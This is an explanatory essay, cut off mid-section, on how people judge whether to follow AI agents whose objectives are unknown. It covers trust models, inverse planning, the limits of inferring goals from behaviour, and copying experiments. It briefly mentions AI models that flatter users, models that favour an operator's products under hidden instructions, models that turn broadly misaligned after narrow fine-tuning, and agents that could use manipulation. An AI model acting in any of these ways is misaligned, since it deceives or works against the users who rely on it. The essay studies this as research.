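# How people decide which AI to follow when its objectives are unknown

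## The choice people face when an AI's objective is unknown

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as editing files, placing orders or sending messages. People who use or supervise agents often have to decide whether to follow one without knowing its objective. Psychologists have long studied how people make the same decision about each other, in research on topics such as trust and social learning (learning from what others do). Engineers have studied it for autopilots and factory controllers, and research on AI agents draws on both fields.

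Suppose the owner of a small online shop wants to move her order records to a new database, and two AI agents propose different plans. The first would copy everything over in a weekend and delete the old database. The second would run both databases side by side for three months. Both proposals seem reasonable, and she cannot check the result in advance without doing most of the job herself. She also does not know what the developers trained either agent for, or what the companies running them have told them to pursue. The first agent may be saving her money, or its training may have rewarded finishing tasks regardless of what happened afterwards. The second may be careful on her behalf, or it may work for a firm that sells storage by the month.

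She could refuse both, but that has a drawback too. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) includes a small formal model of this dilemma. A person faces a problem ω and can either delegate it to an AI without effort or put attention into understanding it, after which they can no longer delegate. The AI's action is ω + b(ω), where b is a bias that is the same for every user. If the problem is hard enough to understand, the AI's biased action is still closer to the right one than the person's own attempt. Delegating can therefore be sensible, but whether it is depends on a bias that the person has to guess.

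### Why the objective is hard to see

An agent's objective is whatever its behaviour works towards. The agent need not be conscious to have one. A chess program's objective, for example, is to win. When theorists need precision, they write the objective as a reward function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome.

A large language model, the kind of system behind most current AI agents, doesn't have its objective written down in quite the way the chess program does. Developers typically show people pairs of answers, record which answer they prefer, and adjust the model until it produces more answers of the preferred kind. The result is an enormous array of numbers, and a user can't read a goal anywhere in it.

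The preferences used in training are also an imperfect record of what people want. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal from psychologists and AI researchers, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that anchoring and other well-known biases distort the ratings. They describe the result of such training as "fragile, shallow alignment" and give two examples from other people's experiments. One is that models often flatter users. The other is that a model given extra training on examples of insecure computer code began to misbehave in a wide variety of settings. The second example seems more troubling for the shop owner. Even with a complete description of the extra training, she probably would not have predicted its effect.

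A company that offers an AI service to the public (the operator) usually gives the model written instructions before the user types anything, and users rarely see them. Most of these instructions presumably cover routine matters of tone and format, but some operators may also tell the model to favour their own products.

Even someone who could see everything an agent has done might not be able to tell its objective, because the same behaviour can serve several objectives. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) built an experiment on this fact in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. In one of their dilemmas, a person must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. One scripted AI adviser recommends the party because being there shows care for the friend. Another recommends it because turning up shows competence and strengthens one's reputation. A third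 recommends staying at home because caring for a friendship also means not overextending oneself. The first two advisers agree here and would disagree only in some other situation, such as when the friend needs a favour that nobody else will hear about.

The participants in that study could at least read the advisers' reasons. The shop owner can also ask her two agents for reasons, but their answers will be shaped by the same training and hidden instructions as the rest of their output.

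### Can it do the job, and is it trying to do mine?

When the shop owner wonders whether she can trust an agent, she is asking both whether it can do the task and whether it is trying to do what she wants.

Competence is how well an agent achieves its own objective, whatever that objective is, so a skilled swindler counts as highly competent. An agent is aligned if, on the matter at hand, its objective matches that of the particular person judging it. Otherwise, it is misaligned.

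This is close to the usage in Paul Christiano's essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, which calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants but may still get it wrong. But his definition is about the operator, and the shop owner isn't the operator. An agent that runs up her storage bill could be perfectly aligned with the storage firm. Anyone who calls an agent "aligned" therefore needs to specify with whom and on what.

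An AI's competence helps the person who follows it only if its objective is right. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally likely states of the world, a and b, and two bets. The first bet gains 1 in state a and loses 1 in state b, and the second does the reverse. A person who has no idea which state she is in expects to get 0 from either bet. An agent with better information assigns probability 0.8 to a when a is true and 0.9 to b when b is true, so it always picks the winning bet, and she gets 1 by delegating to it. If the agent's objective is reversed but its beliefs stay the same, it always picks the losing bet, and she gets −1. The accuracy that made the agent worth following now makes it more harmful than an agent with the same reversed objective but no information about the state.

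Misalignment is rarely so complete in practice. Herrmann and colleagues point out that people let advisers manage their investments despite fees they would rather not pay, and rely on doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like. They do so because the expert's competence outweighs the mismatch in objectives.

How much mismatch a person can tolerate depends on how much she is handing over. Suppose first that person and agent share the same values, and that she wants to be willing to delegate any decision whatever. A theorem that the paper takes from earlier work by Dorst and colleagues then requires what they call total trust:

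E_person[ X | E_agent(X) ≥ t ] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

The condition is that whenever she learns the agent expects something to be worth at least t, she comes to expect that too. If the agent's values may also differ from hers, the condition is stricter. When she learns what the agent believes and values, she must agree with its preference between any two acts, and hardly any real agent will meet this requirement.

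For a limited kind of job, the standard is much lower, and a misaligned agent can be the rational choice if it is accurate enough or has options that the person choosing lacks. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of options available to an agent its reach. Greater reach also carries a risk, since the extra options may include sophisticated manipulation.

This theory describes ideal reasoners who maximise expected utility, so it cannot be used to predict what real people do. Herrmann and colleagues admit that its assumption rarely holds, least of all for neural networks. Still, it means the shop owner doesn't have to find an agent that shares her outlook on life, which would be impossible. She only needs one whose objective matches hers when it comes to moving a database.

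### Two older analyses of trust

The split between competence and alignment is a coarser version of a distinction that management researchers drew for trust in colleagues and bosses. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. The paper traces trust to three perceived qualities. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a good analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster in particular, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable, which rules out somebody who consistently puts profit above everything, unless the truster accepts that principle.

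Ability, integrity and benevolence can vary separately. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee choosing a mentor who is brilliant and honest but has no attachment to the employee. The employee might not confess a mistake to this mentor, because an honest manager might use the confession for the good of the company. They also separate trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees won't trust that boss with bad news. Similarly, months of consistent behavior alone don't show that an AI agent's objective suits you.

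Nine years later, in *Trust in automation*, Lee and See applied these ideas to machines, using three bases of trust that Lee had proposed earlier with Neville Moray. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it. Lee and See match performance to ability, process to integrity, and purpose to benevolence.

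The scheme fits autopilots well but AI agents less well, for two reasons. First, Lee and See describe performance as success in achieving the goals of the operator, the person at the controls. An agent that is very good at pursuing other goals therefore counts as a poor performer, and this definition doesn't distinguish it from an incompetent agent that shares the operator's goals. Second, purpose rests on the designer's intent, and Lee and See expect people to trust a machine's purpose when somebody has told them what that intent was. An autopilot's manual is enough for this, but a trained model's actual objective can differ from both the designer's intent and the operator's instructions, which can also differ from each other. Even an honest statement of intent therefore doesn't establish which objective the model has.

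According to Lee and See, people also infer a system's process from its performance, and its purpose from its process. A run of good results can therefore persuade someone that a system shares their objective. But a competent, misaligned agent can also produce good results for as long as its objective and the person's happen to require the same actions.

Integrity doesn't correspond neatly to either question in the two-question version, but it may be the most practical of the three qualities. An agent that reliably follows a rule the shop owner accepts, such as never deleting data without a tested backup, might be worth using even if its objective differs somewhat from hers.

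### Trusting, relying, and three ways to follow

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to take a risk. Lee and See define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. They draw on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. As an attitude, trust comes a step earlier in this sequence than the willingness Mayer and colleagues describe. It is a person's sense that the agent will serve their interests, while reliance is the behaviour of following, copying or accepting what the agent does.

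Lee and See have a good reason to distinguish trust from reliance. An operator may trust a machine but be too busy to switch it on, and anyone who inferred trust from behaviour would wrongly conclude that the operator distrusted it. A person may also have to rely on a system that they do not trust much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Either way, the damage comes from how people rely on the system. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost their benefits. Researchers can score whether reliance was well placed in several ways, and a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for any of them.

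People can rely on an agent in different ways, and a finding about one may not hold for the others. One way is to copy a demonstration, which is any behaviour of an agent that a person can watch and could copy or approve, whether or not anybody meant it as a lesson. The agent, called the demonstrator, acts for its own objective in its own situation, so the watcher has to work out whether the same action would serve her objective. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas start from this problem in *A rational framework for group-based selective social learning*, noting that other people's behaviour is not equally valuable to learn from when their goals may differ dramatically from one's own. Theorists can state as a formula how an agent's competence and the similarity of its objective to the watcher's combine to make it worth copying.

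Advice differs from behavior that people only watch because the adviser addresses it to somebody. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its model covers only learning from others by watching them, and the paper states that extending it to teaching, where the agent picks its actions for the observer's benefit and not for its own goal, "is not trivial". An adviser can give people new information but can also flatter or mislead them. The person who takes advice still makes the decision and carries it out.

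An overseer is whoever decides whether an AI system's behaviour goes ahead, gets corrected or stops. Once the overseer approves an action, the agent acts on the world directly, so a mistake about its objective can lead to a deleted database without anyone doing anything further.

People treat these roles differently, at least in hypothetical choices. Park and colleagues let 121 participants in the United States and Britain get to know three AI advisers over eight dilemmas, then asked which they would use for new tasks. Participants refused all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about letting an adviser draft a message for review, and 38% of choices about letting one act for them. The consulting and acting figures can be compared fairly because they come from the same six tasks. The drafting figure comes from other situations, so it is harder to compare with them.

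The participants' preferences also changed. While reading advice, they most often chose the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite option (40% of choices). An adviser that argued from their values and recommended the option those values favoured got only 31%. In the new tasks, no adviser was reliably chosen more often than the others. People apparently like to consult an adviser that disagrees with them but are less keen to have it act for them. The tasks were hypothetical, however, so participants lost nothing by choosing badly. They also did not see how any adviser would handle the new tasks and had to judge each one by its replies to the earlier dilemmas. A language model had written those replies beforehand, and they spelled out the adviser's reasons.

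Many experiments have studied how people respond to advice. Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that measure whether people accept an AI's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. This measure mostly tests whether people can judge an AI's competence. The advice concerns a fact, and wrong advice counts as an error whether the AI failed or was pursuing a different objective. The review selected for advice studies, so it cannot show how often researchers have studied copying.

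Experiments on copying mostly use human demonstrators or simulated agents in simple games. Few have people watch a real AI system with an unknown objective and then decide whether to copy it. An advantage of simulated agents is that the experimenter chose their objectives, and so can tell whether a participant followed the right agent. With a commercial AI agent, even its developers may be unable to tell.

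## Calculating whether an agent is worth copying

Copying is the easiest kind of reliance to analyse because the person copying just repeats what the agent did. Taylor-Davies and colleagues wrote formulas that combine an agent's competence with how similar its objective is to the person's own, then tested in experiments whether people choose whom to copy as the formulas predict.

Earlier research on whom animals and people copy focused mostly on competence. Competence is enough for sticklebacks, since they all prefer places with more food. But a vegan in a restaurant, another of the paper's examples, shouldn't copy a committed meat-eater's order, no matter how well the meat-eater knows the menu.

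### From an objective to a choice

A small game with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. A watcher earns 10 points for gem A and 1 point for gem C. She has to pick one of two closed boxes. She knows that one holds an A and the other a C, but not which is which. An agent that can see inside picks first, and she may copy it. The agent either shares her values or has them reversed, with 1 point for A and 10 for C.

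Taylor-Davies and colleagues give every agent m its own reward function, which they call a utility function and write as U^(m). From it they derive Q^(m)(s, a), the total reward that agent m can expect, by its own values, if it takes action a in situation s. This total includes later rewards that result from the action, but they count for less. In the gem game, actions have no later effects, so Q is just the number of points.

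They then assume that agents usually choose well but not always. The softmax rule expresses this:

P( agent m takes action a in situation s ) ∝ exp( Q^(m)(s, a) / β )

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the exponential for each available action by the sum of all of them gives the probabilities. The number β measures how noisy the agent's choices are. When β is close to zero, the agent almost always takes its best action, and when β is very large, it picks more or less at random. In this model, a competent agent is one with a low β.

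With β set to 4.5, an aligned agent picks gem A with probability

exp(10/4.5) / [ exp(10/4.5) + exp(1/4.5) ] = 0.88

and a misaligned agent picks it with probability 0.12. The rule also makes expensive mistakes rarer than cheap ones. If C were worth 9 points, the same aligned agent would pick A only 56% of the time, since it would lose very little by getting it wrong.

### From a choice back to an objective

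The watcher has the opposite problem. She sees the choice and wants to know the objective, so she has to run the rule backwards and ask which objective would have made the observed actions sensible. Psychologists call this inverse planning, and engineers call a closely related set of methods inverse reinforcement learning. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

p( U^(m) | O^(m) ) ∝ p( U^(m) ) × the product of P( a | s, U^(m) ) over all observed pairs (s, a)

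Here O^(m) is everything she has seen agent m do. The left side is the probability that the agent has a certain objective, given what she saw. She finds it by multiplying the probability she gave that objective beforehand by the probability of each observed action if the agent had that objective.

Suppose she starts out thinking the agent is as likely to be aligned as not. She watches it choose between an A and a C that she can see, and it takes the A. An aligned agent does this with probability 0.88 and a misaligned one with probability 0.12, so her probability that it is aligned rises from 0.50 to 0.88. A second choice of A raises it to 0.98. Each A multiplies the odds of alignment by about 7.4, and each C divides them by the same amount, so an A followed by a C would return her probability to 0.50.

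The result also depends on her starting belief. If she had initially put the probability that the agent was aligned at only 0.1, the same two choices would have raised it to 0.86. Taylor-Davies and colleagues use a neutral starting belief for everybody, but they mention that a more realistic model might have people initially assume that others share their tastes.

### What a copied choice is worth

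The best agent to copy is the one whose actions bring the watcher the most by her own values, which means the one with the highest

E[ R( τ^(m) ; U^ego ) ]

where τ^(m) is the sequence of actions agent m takes, U^ego is the watcher's own utility function, and R adds up the reward those actions bring under it. E stands for the expected value.

An aligned agent with β = 4.5 will pick A 88% of the time, so copying its next choice is worth 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 1, or 8.93 points. Copying a misaligned agent of the same competence is worth 2.07. The watcher weights these two figures by her probability that the agent is aligned:

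| What she has seen | Probability that the agent is aligned | Expected points from copying its next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 5.50 |
| One choice of A | 0.88 | 8.11 |
| Two choices of A | 0.98 | 8.80 |

Most of the gain comes from the first observation. The second adds 0.69 points, and all further observations together could add only about 0.12 more, because even an agent she knows to be aligned sometimes picks the wrong gem.

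An aligned agent that acts at random is worth 5.5 points to her, exactly what she would get by opening a box at random herself. The competent misaligned agent, at 2.07, is much worse than guessing. (If she were sure that it was misaligned, she could of course take the other box.)

Taylor-Davies and colleagues summarise the relationship like this:

E[ R( τ^(m) ; U^ego ) ] ∝ sim( U^ego, U^(m) ) × E[ R( τ^(m) ; U^(m) ) ]

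In words, what the watcher gets from copying an agent grows with what the agent gets for itself and with the similarity, sim, between their objectives. They offer this as an intuition and leave the similarity function open. To illustrate it, they simulated agents walking across a small grid to one of its corners, with various objectives and amounts of noise, and scored each walk by the imitator's values. The similarity function they used there was

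sim( U^ego, U^(m) ) = Σ_i |U_i^ego − 0.5| × ( 1 − |U_i^ego − U_i^(m)| )

Each i is a feature of the options, such as colour, and each U_i lies between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning indifference. The first factor is how strongly the watcher cares about the feature, and the second is how close the agent's taste is to hers. If she cares only about colour, the agent's taste in shapes does not affect the similarity.

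The product formula gives wrong answers when objectives conflict. Its similarity function is never negative, so the formula implies that a more competent misaligned agent is always at least as good to copy as a less competent one. In the gem game, however, copying a misaligned agent earns the watcher 5.5 points when the agent acts at random and only 2.07 when it is competent. The formula works again if every return is measured relative to the 5.5 points from a random choice and similarity can range from −1 to 1. The competent misaligned agent then gets 3.43 points more than chance for itself, and whoever copies it gets 3.43 points less than chance. Herrmann and colleagues' example of the two bets had the same structure.

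This problem doesn't affect the experiments Taylor-Davies and colleagues ran, because they considered only agents of equal competence. In that case the formula reduces to copying whoever has the most similar objective. Since the watcher can't see objectives directly, she gives each agent a weight w^(m), the similarity she expects after watching it, and copies agent m with probability proportional to exp( w^(m) / β_ego ). This is the softmax rule again, now applied to the watcher, who also makes mistakes. Taylor-Davies and colleagues leave for later work the question of how people trade competence against similarity when no agent is best on both.

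A watcher who has inferred an agent's objective could plan her own way to reach it instead of copying the agent. That might be better, since her results would no longer depend on the agent's skill and she could deal with situations she had never seen it handle. But this takes much more computation, and people copy partly to avoid it. Inferring an objective in a complicated environment usually means solving the whole planning problem once for each candidate objective.

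### Getting the noise or the list of objectives wrong

The watcher in the gem game knew that β was 4.5. Suppose instead that the agent is very clumsy, with a β of 45. An aligned agent then picks A 55% of the time and a misaligned one 45%, so two choices of A should raise her probability of alignment only to 0.60. If she still assumes a β of 4.5, she will raise it to 0.98. She will then expect 8.80 points from copying the next choice, when the correct figure is 5.59. An incompetent agent is therefore a poor one to copy, and its choices are weak evidence of its objective. Anyone who overestimates its competence will become too sure of that objective.

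She also knew that there were only two possible objectives. A third kind of agent might take whichever gem is nearer, and A might happen to be nearer every time. If this agent makes mistakes as often as the others, every choice of A supports it as much as it supports the aligned agent. A watcher who starts out thinking all three kinds are equally likely can then never become more than 50% sure that the agent is aligned, however many of these choices she sees. To become surer, she would have to see a choice where the aligned agent and the nearest-gem agent would take different gems, and finding such choices takes skill.

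*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses both difficulties in general. Combining observations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity between objectives. The other difficulty looks harder to remove, because inferring an objective from behaviour requires a model of how the two are related, and Skalse and Abate think no realistic model will ever be entirely correct. Most models in use assume that the agent does the best thing, with some noise, but people depart from this in systematic ways. For instance, they are sensitive to risk, and they discount the future along a different curve from the one most of these models assume. A slightly wrong model might give a slightly wrong objective or a completely wrong one. An empirical study they cite, by Chan and colleagues (2021), found that wrong models can cause large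 errors and that better models reduce them.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues also make the simplifying assumption that the agents being copied do not learn while the watcher observes them. But companies that run AI agents can replace the underlying model at any time. Everything the watcher saw before such a change is evidence about the old version, and the formulas have no term for how much of it still applies to the new one.

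### Odd goals or poor planning?

Even unlimited observations of an agent cannot reveal whether its harmful action came from a bad objective or from a good one pursued badly. If the shop owner's first agent deletes the old database and the new copy turns out to be corrupt, the deletion looks the same whether the agent's objective gave no weight to recovering lost data or the agent did value recovery but failed to foresee the need for it.

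Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle this. They describe an agent by two things. One is its reward function, R. The other is its planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy, π, a complete account of what the agent does in every situation. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. An observer who knows the policy perfectly has to find a pair that produces it:

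p( R ) = π

Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π, which is enough to prove the theorem. So if nothing is known about how an agent plans, its behaviour is compatible with any objective.

A simple case in the gem game is an agent with reversed values that also plans backwards, so it tends to pick whatever it values least. Its choice probabilities are proportional to exp(−value/4.5), and it picks A 88% of the time, just as the aligned agent does. The watcher could see a million choices, each in a different situation, and still be unable to tell the two apart. A new situation was enough to distinguish the agent that took the nearest gem.

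We can't reject the second explanation just by choosing the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure the backwards agent is about as simple as the aligned one, because a program that looks for the smallest value is no longer than one that looks for the largest. Some other strange explanations are among the simplest of all, such as an agent with no preferences that just happens to follow π, or an agent whose only goal is to do whatever π prescribes. Any program that explains the behaviour can already generate π, and a few more lines convert it into either of these.

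The last part of their argument is less secure. They conjecture that a reasonable account of a human being, with real goals and real biases, must be considerably longer than the strange ones. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point out that people have looked for a simple account for thousands of years without finding one. But human behaviour is complicated too, and goals plus biases may be the shortest way to generate it, even though that account is long. Similarly, laws plus starting conditions may be the shortest way to generate everything that physicists observe, although nobody has found a complete version of those either. If goals plus biases are the shortest way to generate human behaviour, a preference for simplicity would narrowly rule out the agent with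 no preferences. It would still not rule out the backwards agent, so the watcher would not know whether the objective was R or its exact opposite.

Yet people judge each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they did not get from observation alone. In the gem calculation, the watcher made such an assumption when she used the softmax rule, under which agents tend to pick what they value. This is reasonable when she is watching another person, whose mind works much like hers, but she has less to go on with an AI agent. Developers train AI agents to score well on something, so an agent is unlikely to reliably seek the worst outcome. But its errors needn't resemble human errors, and she may mistake an unfamiliar one for a strange goal.

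None of this matters if she only wants to copy the agent's next choice between an A and a C, because the backwards agent and the aligned agent will do the same thing, and copying either is worth 8.93 points. Skalse and Abate make a similar observation about machines that learn by imitation. The inferred goal doesn't have to be the true one if it helps the machine imitate, but it does if somebody wants to understand the agent's motives. An overseer more often needs to understand the motives. If a developer improves the backwards agent's planning so that it picks what it values most, it will take C 88% of the time, and everyone who follows it will lose 6.85 points per choice.

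*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates the impossibility result and describes a way to get around it by learning how behaviour relates to reward on tasks where the reward is already known. In an earlier study of this kind, researchers estimated a driver's expertise by relying on the fact that drivers don't want to hit obstacles. Similarly, if the watcher knew that an agent valued A on a practice task and saw it take A 88% of the time, she could calculate that β was 4.5 and use that value later. This works only if the agent's objective on the practice task is certain and the agent plans the same way on other tasks. The first condition is hard to meet for an AI agent whose objective is unknown, because its instructions don't establish what it pursues.

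### A known objective still leaves the agent's beliefs open

Even if an observer knew that an agent was competent and exactly what its objective was, she might not be able to predict its behaviour in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows why, using the example of an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The AI aims to maximise a known outcome and has correctly learned the effects of both treatments. In the patients it has seen, treatment 1 succeeds 60% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 40%.

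A doctor now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the disease that the AI might have, both of which fit all observations so far exactly. In the first, treatment 1 will succeed in 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 in 20%. In the second, treatment 0 will succeed in 80% and treatment 1 in 40%. The AI will choose whichever treatment has the higher success rate in its own model, but its record doesn't show which model it has.

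Bellot and colleagues derive a condition under which an observer can be certain that a competent agent will not take a particular action in a new setting. The observer can in principle compute this condition from the agent's past behaviour, and it is easier to meet when the new setting resembles circumstances that were already common in the old one. The guarantee is modest, but it may be all an overseer needs if the action it excludes is the dangerous one. The proof assumes that the agent always does what is best according to its own beliefs, and few real agents are that consistent.

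An aligned agent with a wrong belief about what the boxes contained would lead the watcher to the wrong gem. This problem didn't arise in the gem game because the agent could see into the boxes.

### When the watcher isn't sure what she wants

The formula for copying contains two objectives, the agent's and the person's own, and so far only the agent's has been uncertain. That was reasonable for the experiments, where participants could learn exactly how many points each item earned them. Outside the laboratory, people are less certain of their own objectives. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. In one study they mention, participants who heard arguments for a different view of what was rational sometimes changed their minds and contradicted themselves.

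This kind of doubt also makes copying less valuable. Suppose the watcher is only 80% sure that A is the gem worth 10 points to her, with a 20% chance that it is C. After she has seen the agent choose A twice, copying it is worth 7.48 points to her instead of 8.80. Watching the agent forever would raise that only to 7.56, because she would still be unsure which gem is worth 10 to her.

Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, prove that a person doesn't always need an assistant whose preferences match hers as closely as possible. In their model, an algorithm picks a shortlist from a larger set of options, and the person chooses from it. She has a true order of preference but perceives it with some noise, so she occasionally gets it wrong.

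In the paper's simplest example, a driver named Alice chooses among three routes. She prefers route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3, but she confuses the first two with probability 0.1, so on her own she takes the best route 90% of the time. An assistant that shared her preferences would shortlist routes 1 and 2, which would not help, because she would still confuse them 10% of the time. A misaligned assistant that preferred route 3 to route 2 would shortlist routes 1 and 3, removing the route she sometimes takes by mistake. Alice never confuses routes 1 and 3, so she would always take the best route.

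Her gain depends on how bad the mistake was. Say route 1 is worth 10 to her. If route 2 is worth 9, she averages 9.9 by herself, and the misaligned assistant adds only 0.1. If route 2 is worth 1, she averages 9.1 by herself and gains 0.9. The gain is large when a poor option is easily mistaken for the best one.

Song and colleagues work out when a wrong ranking helps a person by comparing two assistants that are identical except that one reverses her order for a single pair of options. The wrong order always helps her if both options are among those she values least, and always hurts her if one of them is her favourite. In the extreme case where only her favourite has any value, the ideal assistant puts it first and ranks the rest from worst to second best. The most harmful assistant ranks the rest in her own order and puts her favourite last.

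For options in between, the effect of misalignment depends on how accurately she judges her own preferences. Misalignment tends to help when one option is far better than the two that the assistant has swapped, those two are clearly apart in her ranking, and she is reasonably accurate. The paper gives a case with four options worth 100, 2, 1 and 1, in which an assistant that swaps the second and third serves her better than one that agrees with her completely. Misalignment hurts when the swapped options are both close to the top, or when she is so unsure that she may well pick the worse option when it is offered.

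These results come from theorems and simulations, with no real people using an assistant. They also require the person to make the final choice herself. Copying an agent leaves no comparison for the agent to make easier, so the gem watcher gains nothing from this kind of misalignment. The shop owner might gain if an agent offered her two migration plans and left out a third that was tempting but bad. But an agent that left out the best plan would also offer her two, and she couldn't tell the difference without knowing about the missing plan.

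## Whom people copy after watching several agents act

The copying formulas describe an ideal watcher. To test how closely people match this ideal, psychologists let participants watch several agents and then record whom the participants copy. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind with 150 adults in Britain. Two of the three researchers later worked on the paper that contains the formulas.

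### Agents with different tastes in gems

Participants moved a marker around an on-screen grid and finished each level by reaching any coloured gem. The experimenters randomly gave each participant one of two reward functions, which set how many points each colour was worth. Participants also lost one point for every step. At the start, they learned the values of only three of the seven colours.

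Before playing a level, participants watched recordings of simulated agents completing it. The agents looked like simple geometric shapes, and each always took the best route for one of the same two reward functions. So in each pair, one agent was aligned with the participant and the other was misaligned. Participants were told in the instructions that the agents were equally capable but might prefer different gems.

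In the first two levels, participants could see everything and could learn which agent went for the gems they wanted. Then 72 of them played two levels in which they could see only the squares near their own marker. They knew what the gems were worth but not where they were, and the recordings showed which way each agent went but not what it collected. The same 72 then played two fully visible levels with new gems of unknown value.

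After the first two levels, the other 78 participants watched two more without playing, in which two new agents joined the original pair. All the gems were new, and one of the new agents made the same choices as the aligned agent participants already knew. The original pair then disappeared, and participants played two levels with more gems of unknown value and only the new agents to copy. They had never seen either new agent choose between gems whose values they knew.

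| What the participant didn't know | Followed the aligned agent, first level | Followed the aligned agent, second level |
|---|---|---|
| Where the gems were | 63 of 72 | 63 of 72 |
| What the gems were worth | 50 of 72 | 55 of 72 |
| What the gems were worth, with new agents | 52 of 78 | 41 of 78 |

Someone choosing blindly would follow the aligned agent half the time. Every result except the last is clearly better than that. (The paper's totals disagree by one participant in a couple of places, which is too little to matter.)

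To decide whom a participant had followed, Taylor-Davies and colleagues compared paths. They measured how far the participant was from an agent at each step, averaged these distances over the path, and calculated

s = exp( − average distance )

Identical paths score 1, and paths an average of one square apart score 0.37. Participants counted as followers of whichever agent's path scored higher against their own. The score compares paths and is unrelated to the similarity between objectives in the copying formula.

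The method counts every participant as following one of the two agents, even those who ignored both when choosing a gem. Those participants would have matched the aligned agent about half the time, so the counts in the table overstate how many people copied it deliberately. If everyone either copied the aligned agent deliberately or in effect chose at random, then 63 of 72 means that 54 people copied deliberately and 18 chose at random, nine of whom happened to match the aligned agent. The same calculation gives 28 and then 38 deliberate copiers out of 72 when the gem values were new, and 26 and then only 4 out of 78 when the agents were new as well.

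### Coin-tossers, curiosity and competence

Some direct evidence of random choice comes from the written explanations participants had to give at the end, in which 53 of them mentioned a random strategy. Taylor-Davies and colleagues take this as a sign that many people hadn't understood the task or weren't motivated to do it well. Those who mentioned randomness scored 131 points on average, and the others scored 156. Participants earned a penny for every five points, so the difference was worth five pence, which gave them little financial reason to try harder.

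Only 16 of the 78 people who met new agents wrote that they had switched to following the one that behaved like the agent they already knew. Those 16 averaged 155 points, and the rest averaged 135. People can follow a rule without being able to describe it, so probably more than 16 followed this one.

The number of participants who followed the aligned agent fell from 52 to 41 in the last level, although nothing about the agents had changed. The paper suggests that participants who had collected one unknown gem in the level before might have been curious about what the other was worth. This could easily account for the drop, since 41 people would have ended up with the aligned agent if about two in five participants had switched gems, whichever they chose first.

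The paper doesn't report how many people switched, and the other group fits the explanation less well. That group also played two levels in a row with gems of unknown value, but their copying of the aligned agent rose from 50 to 55. Perhaps curiosity swayed them less because they had seen the agent collecting their favourite gems, and so trusted it more than the 78 trusted an agent they knew only by its resemblance to another.

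A more serious worry is that participants may have been judging the agents' competence rather than their preferences, thinking that all the agents wanted the same gems and some were better at getting them. The instructions ruled this out, but Taylor-Davies and colleagues admit that some people may have believed it anyway, and that the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Many participants wrote that they followed the agent with a preference for high scores, which could mean either. The distinction didn't affect anyone's points in the game.

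### When payoffs are related but not the same

The misaligned agents in the gem experiment had a different reward function from the participants, who did best by ignoring them. Most people we could learn from differ from us less than that. A friend's favourite restaurant may not be yours, but you will probably like it more than one chosen at random. In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024) studied how people use information from others whose interests partly overlap with their own.

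The task was a kind of bandit, a game where people choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. Each participant had 14 clicks to collect as much reward as possible from a grid of 121 covered tiles, where nearby tiles gave similar rewards. Participants played in groups of four real people and were told they were scientists collecting salt from alien oceans, each looking for a different salt. Each person therefore had a different grid, but the grids were correlated at about 0.6. The high-reward areas were in roughly the same places for everyone, but the best tile usually differed. Copying another participant's best tile would therefore usually give a good reward but rarely the highest one.

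Participants could see all their colleagues' choices and earnings. Witt et al. compared four models of how people might use this information.

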